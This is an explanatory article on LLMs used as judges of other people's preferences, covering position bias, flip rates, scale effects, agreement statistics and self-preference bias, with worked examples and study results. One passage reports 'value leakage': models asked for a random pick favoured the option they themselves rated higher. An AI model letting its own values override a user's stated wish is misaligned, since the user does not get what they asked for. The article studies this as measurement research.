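# Language models as judges of preferences they do not hold

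## What it means to judge by someone else's preference

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Developers once had to ask people which of two answers from such a program was better. Now they often ask another language model, a practice researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score an answer or choose between answers. Companies and universities use LLM judges to rank chatbots, filter training data and provide feedback for training newer models.

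Much of this work assumes a single scale of quality on which most people would agree. Personalized assistants and simulated opinion polls cannot rely on that assumption, because they depend on judging which answer a particular person or group would prefer. The model acting as judge also has tendencies of its own. A model's *own preferences* are the choices it makes when the prompt supplies no persona or profile; the term implies nothing about feelings. The *target preference* is the one the prompt asks the judge to apply, whoever holds it.

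### How a judge produces a verdict

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines an evaluation as whatever the model generates when given the item to be judged combined with a context, usually a prompt template. The model therefore produces verdicts the same way it produces answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints a well-known template from MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants. Its instructions are to act as an impartial judge, weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and avoid favouring an answer for its length or its place in the order. The user's question follows, then the two answers, labelled A and B. The model writes a short explanation and ends with A, B, or C for a tie. Other templates leave out the tie, or split it into "both good" and "both bad".

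A judge can also score each answer separately, say from 1 to 5, and the answer with the higher score wins. This takes fewer judgments when there are many answers, since ten answers need ten scores but forty-five pairwise comparisons. Scoring is also a different task from comparing. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark of how well LLM judges tell good conversations from flawed ones, ranked the same judges by both methods, and the two rankings agreed only broadly, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

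The scoring format also limits what a verdict can express. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score the same 15,406 answers in several formats. Accept-or-reject verdicts left the top score tied for 77–78% of prompts. A 0–100 scale did better, but the judges mostly used multiples of five, which made the scale equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels. Ties matter when the question is whose preference to apply, because two readers may strongly disagree about which answer is better even when both answers score a 4.

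A reward model does a similar job. To build one, a developer takes a language model, adds a small layer that outputs a single number, and trains it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the preferred one. The trained model scores an answer without explaining the score. A standard reward model also takes no instruction about whose preferences to apply, because it learns those of whoever labelled the training pairs.

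### From choices to scores

Both kinds of system lean on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a pile of pairwise choices into one score per answer. Give each answer a strength p greater than zero. The probability that answer i beats answer j is then

P(i beats j) = p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)).

Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives an equivalent form:

P(i beats j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

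Only differences between scores count, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Suppose A beats B in 75% of comparisons. The odds are 3 to 1, and A's score exceeds B's by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. If B beats C by 2 to 1, B's score exceeds C's by about 0.69. The differences add up to 1.79, so A should beat C by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. Training a reward model uses the same formula in reverse, adjusting the model to make −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) small on average, which pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's.

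The model gives each answer one score, regardless of who is choosing. If half the labellers pick A nine times in ten and the other half pick B nine times in ten, each answer wins half of the pooled comparisons. The model then gives A and B equal scores, even though no labeller is indifferent between them.

### Three tasks that look alike

In an invented example, a user asks how to train for a ten-kilometre run eight weeks away. Answer A is a 600-word plan with a heading for each week and a section on injuries. Answer B is four sentences of advice to run three times a week, lengthen one run each week, and rest when something hurts. Ines is a nurse on night shifts. According to her profile, she reads on her phone and has nearly always picked the shorter answer.

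The first task is to give a default verdict on the question "Which answer is better?" The prompt names nobody, so no fact about Ines could make the verdict wrong. Many judges would choose A. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini was given pairs with equal content and chose the more elaborate version every time.

A persona is a description of a person, group, role or character. A model adopts one when it answers as whoever is described, for example in response to "You are Ines, a nurse on night shifts. Which answer do you prefer?" The model may sound convincing, mentioning sore feet and a short break, and still choose an answer that Ines would not prefer. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B took on the identity of historical figures in every case when prompted to, while its internal representations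 of what is true did not shift. That finding concerns facts rather than tastes, but it is a reason to assess how a model speaks separately from which answer it chooses. Persona prompts are also ambiguous. "You are a doctor" may call up a doctor's expertise, bedside manner or taste in reading, and these can favour different answers.

A model can predict a third party's preference as an outside observer, answering a prompt such as "Here is Ines's profile. Which answer would she prefer?" *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) used this form, asking for the response "that the user would most likely prefer". The question about Ines has a factual answer, which is what she chose or would choose.

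Published work uses the last two interchangeably. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, sampled 47 papers that simulate people with language models and found that they variously used "You are a…", "Think of a…" and an interview format. In their tests on five open models, the choice of format affected how closely the simulated answers matched real survey answers, so a success rate measured with one wording does not carry over to another.

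### What counts as a correct verdict

Only Ines's own choice can show that a judge predicted her preference correctly. A choice made by the person whose preference is being judged is a *first-person label*. Dong and colleagues treat such labels as always accurate, which is a little generous, because Ines chose only once and might choose differently next week. A first-person label also cannot explain why a judge was wrong. If Ines's profile had said only "nurse, aged 41", nobody could have worked out from it that she likes short answers, but her label would show only that the judge had made an error.

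For a group, the natural standard is the distribution of its members' answers. Lutz and colleagues compared the probabilities a model assigned to each survey option with the real group's distribution, using the Wasserstein distance. This is roughly how much probability one would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. A judge that matches the group well can be less accurate about individuals. If 70% of night-shift nurses prefer B, a judge that answers B for every nurse is right about 70% of them but represents the group as unanimous. A judge that answers B at random 70% of the time reproduces the group's distribution exactly, but is right about an individual nurse only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

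A written rubric makes the standard explicit. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, gives an example about wartime statisticians deciding which parts of an aircraft to reinforce. An answer that only names the areas with the fewest bullet holes earns 3 points out of 10. One that also explains that aircraft hit in those areas did not come back earns 9 or 10. Anyone can check a score against this rubric, but that doesn't show that Ines would have written the same one. Putting criteria in the prompt also doesn't guarantee that the judge applies them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that models often use their own interpretation of a criterion such as fluency instead. Researchers also define these criteria inconsistently. Chehbouni and colleagues compared three papers that used the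 same set of rated summaries. In one, the judge was given no definition of fluency, and in another, the researchers made up their own.

The most common standard is the opinion of an outside human, because outsiders are easy to hire. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labelled the emotions in their own posts. Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. Outsiders who shared the author's age group, gender and race scored 0.32 on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and spurious labels. Other outsiders scored 0.28 and the models 0.40. The models also agreed with one another more than the human annotators did, so agreement among outsiders is poor evidence that they have read the author correctly. Emotions are not preferences, but Dong and colleagues found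 that outsiders often misjudge survey opinions too. A majority vote of three outsiders who had read a respondent's profile matched the respondent's actual answer 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If a model matches an outside human, it can replace that human as a judge, which may be all a developer needs, but the match does not show that either is right about the person whose preference is in question.

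### An illustrative model of a verdict

A simple formula helps to keep the influences on a verdict apart. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data in this form:

log-odds of choosing A = (own weight × own preference) + (target weight × target preference) + position + noise.

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. A value of 0 means a 50% chance of choosing A, 1 means 73%, 2 means 88%, and −2 means 12%. Each preference is positive if it favours A and negative if it favours B. The position term adds a fixed amount to whichever answer comes first. Noise covers anything else that changes between runs, such as the wording of the prompt.

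Statisticians already model judges this way, but with a single quality scale instead of the illustration's two preferences. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the log-odds as a judge's sensitivity times the gap in quality, plus terms for position, length and answers from the judge's own model family. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sum with a term for each judge's affinity for particular models.

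The example now adds Tomas, who likes detailed plans and prefers A. The judge itself also prefers A. Each preference is either +1 or −1, and the example leaves out position and noise. The table gives the chance that each of four judges is right.

| Own weight | Target weight | Right about Tomas (prefers A) | Right about Ines (prefers B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 88% | 27% |
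| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 88% |

The judges' own preferences agree with Tomas's, so all four look equally good on his case, including the one that his profile doesn't affect. Success on his case therefore doesn't show that a judge can apply someone else's preference. The judges' results differ sharply for Ines, whose preferences conflict with their own.

Real test sets contain many cases like Tomas's. On PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations rated by the people who held them, Dong and colleagues report that a judge picked the user's preferred answer 72.8% of the time with a profile of the user and 68.5% without one. They attribute both figures to Command R+, but elsewhere in the paper they give 72.8% as GPT-4's figure, so the four-point gap is uncertain. Either way, most of the judge's apparent success did not depend on knowing about the user.

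Answer order also sways a judge more easily when its own preference conflicts with the person's. Suppose the judge with equal weights also has a position term of 1 in favor of the first answer. For Tomas, it chooses A 95% of the time when A comes first and 73% when A comes second, so A is the likelier verdict in either order. For Ines, her preference and the judge's own cancel, and the judge picks whichever answer comes first 73% of the time.

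Showing a judge the same pair of answers in both orders reveals any position effect. Gondara and colleagues write the margin towards the first-shown answer as q + b in one order and −q + b in the other, so half the difference gives the preference q and half the sum gives the position effect b. Liu and colleagues show that averaging the two orders still understates how strongly a judge responds to differences between answers, so a strong position effect can make a judge look indifferent to the target. For example, if a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, its fitted sensitivity near equality falls to about 36% of the true value.

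Swapping the order of the answers cannot separate q into the judge's own preference and the target preference. Xu and colleagues proved a related result for judges that favour a trait such as elaborateness. Whether one attributes the trait's effect to the answer's quality or to the judge's bias, the predicted verdicts are the same. In their data from real judges, collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not help distinguish the two explanations, so the missing information has to come from elsewhere. For Ines and Tomas, one can run the judge without a profile to find its own preference and take the target preference from first-person labels. One can also swap the profiles while keeping the answers and their order fixed. If the formula holds, only the target term then changes. The judge's *steerability* is how far its verdict follows a target preference stated in the prompt. The formula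 may well fail here, since a persona could also change the formula's weights.

### Consistency, bias and calibration

*Consistency* is the degree to which a judge returns the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed, as on a second run, after a harmless rewording, or with the answers in the other order. The verdicts must also agree with each other, so a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is inconsistent even if it repeats each choice every time. Chehbouni and colleagues link consistency to random error, which measurement theorists discuss under the term "reliability". A judge can be perfectly consistent without being useful to Ines, for example by always picking the longer answer.

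*Bias* is error that leans in one direction. Katoch and colleagues point out that extra comparisons don't remove it, but only narrow the interval around a wrong value. Disagreement between graders can look like noise and still be bias. In a simulated example by Dubois and colleagues, a standard measure of agreement between graders was below zero, but rose substantially once the analysis subtracted each grader's habitual severity. Whether a tendency counts as bias also depends on whose preferences are being judged, so a taste for long answers leads to errors when judging for Ines but helps when judging for Tomas.

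A judge is well *calibrated* when its stated confidence matches how often its verdicts are right. If it reports 80% confidence on a hundred verdicts, about eighty of them should be correct. Calibration also depends on the choice of labels. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes adjusting each judge's probabilities to fit human ratings of the texts being compared. A judge adjusted this way may be far too confident when it predicts the preferences of a reader with unusual tastes.

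### Four causes of error

Suppose the judge chooses A for Ines. The choice may be due to random or positional noise, in which case running the judge again or swapping the order of the options may reverse it.

A model influenced by its own preferences would make more consistent errors, mostly in favor of the answers it chooses by default. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) uses "value leakage" to mean cases in which a model's values influence its answer against the user's explicit or implied wishes. In one test, a user asked for a random pick between two leisure activities, and several models more often picked the one they had rated higher in a separate conversation.

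The judge may also lack information. Dong and colleagues use the term "persona sparsity" for cases where a profile contains too little information relevant to the question. For example, knowing that someone is a doctor does not reveal which drinks they like. Solving this problem requires a fuller profile, since improving the judge would not supply the missing information.

The last cause is the judge's failure to use information in the prompt. Ines's profile records her past choices, but the verdict would have been the same without them. A single wrong verdict doesn't show whether the judge failed to use the profile or the profile contained too little information. Adding the decisive fact to the prompt distinguishes the two, because the verdict should change if information was missing but may stay the same if the judge was failing to use what it had. The causes also combine, because when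 a profile has no effect, only the model's own preference and the order of the answers are left to determine the verdict.

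## How repeatable a judge's verdicts are

Random and positional noise is the easiest of the four causes of error to measure, because rerunning a judge or swapping the order of the answers requires no labels. Nearly all the judges below worked without a persona or profile. Adding one can make verdicts less stable, so these results are a baseline for the harder task of judging for Ines.

### Running the same judgment again

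A question's *flip rate* is the share of repeated runs that disagree with the most common verdict. If fifty runs give A forty times, B eight times and a tie twice, the flip rate is 20%. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each judge 29 pairs of answers fifty times and found an average flip rate of 13.6%. Few questions were near that average. About three in ten had no flips, a similar share had rates above 20%, and one reached 56%. The study is small. Yagubyan also chose pairs in which the two answers were similar in quality, so a typical test set would probably produce fewer flips. The order of the answers was shuffled across runs, so position effects may account for some of the flips.

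Those runs used the models' default temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. Verdicts can still change at temperature zero, though many researchers use that setting expecting identical output every time. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times on the same comparisons at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% overall, but about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict changed at least once. Ayyagari suspects the cause is small rounding differences that arise when cloud servers process requests together, but did not test this.

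Much of this noise averages out in a leaderboard, which combines hundreds of verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro put the same models at the top in all ten runs, while the noisier Sonnet judges reshuffled their top three or top five in about half of the comparisons between runs. A judge choosing one answer for Ines has no other verdicts to average over, so for personalization the flip rate on single close pairs matters more than the stability of a ranking.

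### Changing the order of the answers

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. It used three benchmarks: MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons that have expert human votes; JudgeBench, with 350 items on which one answer is objectively correct; and RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer.

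The researchers' agreement protocol compares one verdict per item with the benchmark's label. The consistency protocol repeats each judgment three to five times in both orders, with caching turned off so that every reply is newly generated. The bias audit, run on MT-Bench, also shows each pair in both orders and records the answers' lengths. All the judges used the same prompt template at temperature zero. The researchers suppressed the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so the figures may not hold for judges that reason at length before choosing.

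Position bias in this study is the absolute difference between one half and the share of comparisons that the first-shown answer wins. Each answer appears first once and second once, so a judge that ignores order and declares no ties should pick the first-shown answer exactly half the time, even if one answer is much better. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, and was below 0.05 for twelve of the 21 judges. It could differ widely between models from the same company: Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 0.125. Norman and colleagues had predicted a bias below 0.05 for three models built to reason, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro met the prediction, but reasoning was suppressed, so this was a weak test of whether reasoning helps.

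The table gives results for five of the judges. Repeatability is 1 when every run returns the same verdict and 0 when the runs agree no more often than they would by chance.

| Judge | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by a swap, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by a swap, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.192 | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.125 | 21.9% |
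| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.004 | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 0.083 | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 0.020 | 15.6% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study and also had the strongest position bias. Norman and colleagues call this combination the consistency–bias paradox, and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed it too. A judge that always picked the first answer would give perfectly repeatable verdicts. They therefore advise checking for position bias whenever repeatability exceeds 0.95.

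MiniMax M2.7 changed nearly as many verdicts after a swap as Qwen 3 8B did, but its changes hardly favoured either position and its repeated runs agreed less. MiniMax's changes therefore look mostly like chance, while Qwen's look mostly like a preference for one position. The two judges need different remedies, but the swap test alone would make them look equally unreliable. *Judging the Judges*, a study by Shi, Ma and colleagues of 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations, also used separate measures for agreement between repeats, agreement between orders, and the tendency to favour one position.

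It is safer to use the published bias values to compare judges than to read them as percentages. Suppose Qwen changed its verdict on 18.9% of pairs, always in favour of the first-shown answer, and declared no ties. The first-shown answer would then win about 59% of comparisons, and the paper's formula would give a bias of 0.09, roughly half the published figure. Ties or a different calculation may explain the gap.

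Most judges were more sensitive to answer order on harder items. From MT-Bench to the harder JudgeBench, the share of verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped rose from 7.7% to 25.3% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 12.7% to 38.0% for GPT-4o-mini. It fell slightly for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The increases fit the earlier illustration, in which position decides the verdict when nothing else strongly favours either answer.

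### Agreement beyond chance

The case for LLM judges first rested on how often they agreed with people. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues, who introduced MT-Bench, reported that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. Such a figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two judges would agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

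Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both judges assigned their verdicts at random but kept their overall proportions of each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

Suppose Tomas and a judge each compare the same 100 pairs of answers, one detailed and one brief, and each picks the detailed answer 85 times. They agree on 80 pairs, choosing the detailed answer on 75 and the brief one on 5. By chance they would both choose the detailed answer on 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of pairs and the brief one on 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.745. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22. If each had picked the detailed answer half the time, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60. A judge that always picked the detailed answer would agree with Tomas on 85% of pairs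 but have a kappa of 0.

On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found raw agreement between 79% and 85% and kappas between 0.38 and 0.51. Chance cannot account for all of the difference, although they attribute it to chance. If the three labels (A, B and tie) were equally common, expected chance agreement would be one third, and 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Much of the difference probably comes from pairs that the human voters called a tie and the judges did not. The raw figure leaves out pairs that the voters called a tie, but kappa appears to include them.

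Judges ranked differently depending on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.875 on JudgeBench but 0.489 on MT-Bench, where every judge had a middling score. The MT-Bench scores may be middling partly because human voters disagree with one another, which limits how well any judge can match them. Even so, a judge's ability to spot the correct answer is poor evidence that it can tell which answer someone would like.

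### Changing the scale or the wording

To test whether wording affects a judge's verdicts, a researcher rewrites the instructions without changing their meaning, runs both versions several times and compares the majority verdicts. Repeated runs are needed because a single changed verdict could be noise. Yagubyan did this with ten questions, two judges and twenty runs per version, and the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases.

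Testing a rating scale also requires converting every score to a common range by subtracting the scale's minimum and dividing by its width. A 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 becomes 0.8, as does an 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on thirteen scales. After conversion, 14.2% of scores differed from those on the 0–5 scale by more than 10 points out of 100. The share was 19.9% for tasks that called for an overall assessment and 11.8% for tasks with a checkable answer. Some of the scales were unrealistic, such as 0.74 to 1.48, and these raised the average. But even an ordinary 0–100 scale moved 24% of the scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by more than 10 points.

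A detailed rubric did not make scores more stable in *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026). Five models rated the political leaning, sentiment or toxicity of 11,700 texts on sixteen scales, with and without a rubric. Changing one feature of the scale, such as its length or whether it included negative numbers, moved scores by about a tenth of the range and put about a fifth of the texts in a different category, for example "moderately toxic" instead of "not toxic". A rubric should have reduced these shifts if vague criteria caused them, so the result suggests that the instability arises when the model turns its assessment into a number. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the closest match between human and model scores on a 0–5 scale, but a scale that suits pooled human ratings may not suit one reader.

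The same problem affects judges of *persona fidelity*, which is how well a reply fits the character a model has been told to play. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, gave judges a profile, a conversation and several candidate replies, only one of which was in character. If the profile described a warm, cooperative person, a wrong reply might come from someone outgoing instead. The judges scored each reply separately, and the researchers counted how often the in-character reply scored higher than an out-of-character one, with ties counting as half.

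When the researchers replaced the five-point scale with a seven-point one, these success rates shifted noticeably across datasets and models, but they plot the shifts without stating their sizes. Stretching all the scores uniformly would not have changed the success rates, so the new scale must have changed which replies scored higher or tied. Ties were probably common. On the hardest dataset, Llama 3.1 had a 58% success rate when ties counted as half, but it scored the right reply above all its rivals in only 4% of groups. A persona-fidelity score depends partly on the number of points on the scale, so results from five-point and seven-point rubrics are not directly comparable.

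### Whether a verdict changes when it should

All these tests ask whether a verdict stays the same when it ought to. A judge could pass them by never changing its verdict at all. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, add a second requirement. A valid judge must keep its verdict after an irrelevant edit and change it after a relevant one. They measure two quantities:

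S = the share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same

R = the share of relevant edits after which the verdict changes.

A judge that always returns the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. The researchers prove that neither quantity limits the other, so no amount of evidence that a judge is stable can show that it responds to what matters.

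In their experiment, seven judges graded scientific claims on whether they went further than the evidence. A relevant edit might widen "the method may improve performance in this basin" to "all basins", or delete "may". Irrelevant edits changed formatting, formality or word order. Three people labelled 478 edited items without knowing which version was the original, and the researchers used only edits whose effect these people confirmed. To compare the judges at similar levels of stability, the researchers converted each judge's grades into verdicts using a separate cut-off that kept S at 0.90 or above.

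On average S was 0.945 and R was 0.319. The judges kept their verdicts after nearly all the irrelevant edits but missed about two thirds of the relevant ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, with an R of 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, with 0.093. The judges noticed edits that widened a claim more often than edits that made it more confident (0.383 against 0.262), and deleting a hedge such as "may" changed only 21% of verdicts. A looser cut-off would have caught more of the relevant edits but also caused more false alarms. The study covers a single criterion. The researchers dropped two kinds of irrelevant edit that added length, because the annotators could not agree that the meaning had stayed the same, so the high S does not show whether padding affects the verdicts.

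The same procedure would work for a judge given a profile. Reordering the sentences in Ines's profile should not change a verdict. A judge that ignored profiles would also pass this test, so the procedure also needs an edit that often should change the verdict, such as replacing "nearly always picks the shorter answer" with "nearly always picks the longer answer".

### Labels that reward surface form

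A judge that misses relevant changes can still agree well with a benchmark, because an answer's form often predicts its label. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on features such as length, punctuation, formatting and hedging words, but not on the answers' meaning. Four of the five public label sets they used contain pairs of answers, while the fifth, HelpSteer2, rates answers one at a time. Guessing would reproduce 50% of the labels for pairs, but predictors shown both answers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, 62.4% of the labels in both RewardBench and its successor, and 54.7% in RM-Bench. RM-Bench was the hardest to predict because its designers deliberately varied the style within each pair.

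RewardBench was designed to keep long answers from winning on length alone. In the released data, always picking the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time.

MT-Bench's human voters may have liked certain styles for their own sake, or better answers may tend to have those styles. Either way, agreement with pooled votes cannot show whether a judge responded to the person named in the prompt or to a style most voters like.

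Norman and colleagues also tested for a preference for length and found almost none. The correlation between the difference in the answers' length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This is surprising, since the judges agreed with most human votes and surface features predict those votes fairly well. GPT-4o-mini's correlation was 0.010, even though it always chose the more elaborate answer in Xu and colleagues' pairs of answers with equal content. A correlation over a whole benchmark can miss a strong effect that appears only when the answers are otherwise equal, so the low figures do not rule out a preference for elaborate answers.

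### What repetition and order-swapping can repair

Repetition helps when errors vary independently from run to run. If a judge is right about a pair 70% of the time, the majority of eleven runs is right 92% of the time. In Yagubyan's data, it took eleven runs on average for the majority to match the fifty-run verdict with 95% probability, and fifteen for the least stable questions. The fifty-run verdict may itself be wrong.

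One judge in the earlier illustration was right about Tomas 88% of the time and about Ines 27% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of eleven independent runs raises its accuracy to about 99.9% for Tomas but lowers it to 5% for Ines. The majority vote reduces the random variation between runs, and that variation was the reason the judge was sometimes right about Ines.

Averaging the log-odds over both orders of the answers cancels the effect of position, as in the earlier formula. With plain verdicts, the usual rule is to accept a winner only if it wins in both orders and to record a tie otherwise. This stops position from deciding the outcome, but it does not show which answer is better. Llama 3.3 70B changed a quarter of its JudgeBench verdicts after a swap, and all of those would become ties under this rule.

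Averaging a judge's verdicts over repeated runs or over both answer positions does not remove a bias toward certain kinds of answers. If a judge favours detailed answers, or its own outputs, those answers still have an advantage in every run and in both positions, so the advantage remains in the average.

Adding different models to a panel helps only as far as their errors differ. If k judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, the panel is equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single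 judge.

Length is one source of error that LLM judges share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges' ratings of an answer's wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. A larger panel of such judges would still treat length as wordiness more than human readers do.

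## How the judge's own preferences enter its verdicts

Two kinds of preference remain after repeated runs and order swaps. A judge may favour text that it or a closely related model wrote. It may also favour answers that fit its own values and beliefs, whoever wrote them. As in the tests of repeatability, most of the judges below worked without a persona or profile.

### When preferring one's own answer is correct

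A strong model often writes the better answer, so a judge that usually picks its own answer may be right. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested five models on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 4,200 words. Each model chose an option and explained its choice, and then judged pairs of such answers. The researchers kept only pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and only verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own answer to another model's 73% of the time, and its own answer was the right one 66% of the time, so bias can explain only a small part of the 73%. Weaker models often preferred another model's answer when their own was right.

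Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the gap between those two percentages into two kinds of error:

excess = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − v).

Here a is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better. The judge's average probability of voting for its own answer is u when that answer is worse and v when it is better. Suppose a is 0.6, u is 0.4 and v is 0.8. The judge then wrongly votes for its own answer in 16% of comparisons and wrongly rejects it in 12%, so the excess is 4 percentage points. The excess is small even though the judge votes for its own worse answers 40% of the time, because it also rejects some of its own better ones. Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on u.

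### Separating self-preference from difficulty

Even a vote for one's own worse answer need not be self-preference. A model that got a maths problem wrong may be unable to recognise a correct solution, in which case its vote is close to a guess. Roytburg and colleagues designed a control for this, the Evaluator Quality Baseline, which has five steps:

1. Take a question on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference model's answer.
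2. Have the judge compare the two answers in both orders, and average the probability it gives to its own.
3. Find other models whose answers to that question were also worse than the reference answer. Put each one in place of the judge's answer and repeat the comparison.
4. Subtract the average probability in step 3 from the probability in step 2.
5. Average these differences over all such questions, and test whether the mean is above zero.

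The question is equally hard at every step, but only step 2 involves the judge's own text. Any difference should therefore come from something about that text rather than from the judge's difficulty with the question.

The researchers reran four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 comparisons. The table gives five of their results, and its third column is the difference between the other two.

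| Judge and test | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for other models' worse answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, maths (MATH500) | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths (MATH500) | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

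On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured, and 51% of the results remained statistically significant. This average understates the effect in the judges that have it. It matches a simple average of the percentage reductions, many of which exceed 100% because the judge treated its own wrong answers more harshly than other models' wrong answers. Among the judges that still favoured themselves, Qwen2.5 72B kept 37% of its originally measured self-preference on maths, though that result is based on only 20 problems, and Gemma 2 9B kept 53% on open-ended requests.

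The negative results also need careful interpretation. The method compares GPT-4's weak summaries and those of newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 with the same reference summaries. It checks that both are worse than the reference, but not that they are equally bad, so GPT-4 may have preferred the newer models' summaries because they were better. On open-ended tasks, other language models decided which answer was worse. Stricter matching, using only models of similar ability or only answers with the same mistake, gave results that were noisier but consistent with the main ones.

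A more capable judge does not solve the problem. On MMLU, the difference rose steadily with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. Asking judges to reason step by step before voting had mixed effects. Llama 3.1 8B still judged its own answers slightly more harshly in the maths test, while the difference for Qwen2.5 14B rose from −2.8 points to 18.4.

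*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a different control and also found that capable judges can be biased. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 questions, and pairs whose average scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale counted as equally good. The researchers then compared how often each judge picked its own answer from these pairs with a baseline that excluded its answers. Greater capability often did not go with lower self-preference, and sometimes went with higher. Having judges compare answers on separate dimensions, instead of giving one overall verdict, reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. The pairs may not have been as equal as intended, because the two scoring models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average.

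Both methods subtract any taste that the judge shares with other models. Suppose the judge and a second model each write Ines a long, detailed training plan, and the judge picks either plan over the four-sentence answer 90% of the time. The difference between the two rates is zero, so the baseline would show no self-preference, even though the verdict would be wrong for Ines 90% of the time. A low self-preference score is therefore reassuring for a leaderboard that compares models, but it is weak evidence that a judge can set its tastes aside for someone else.

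### Disguising the author

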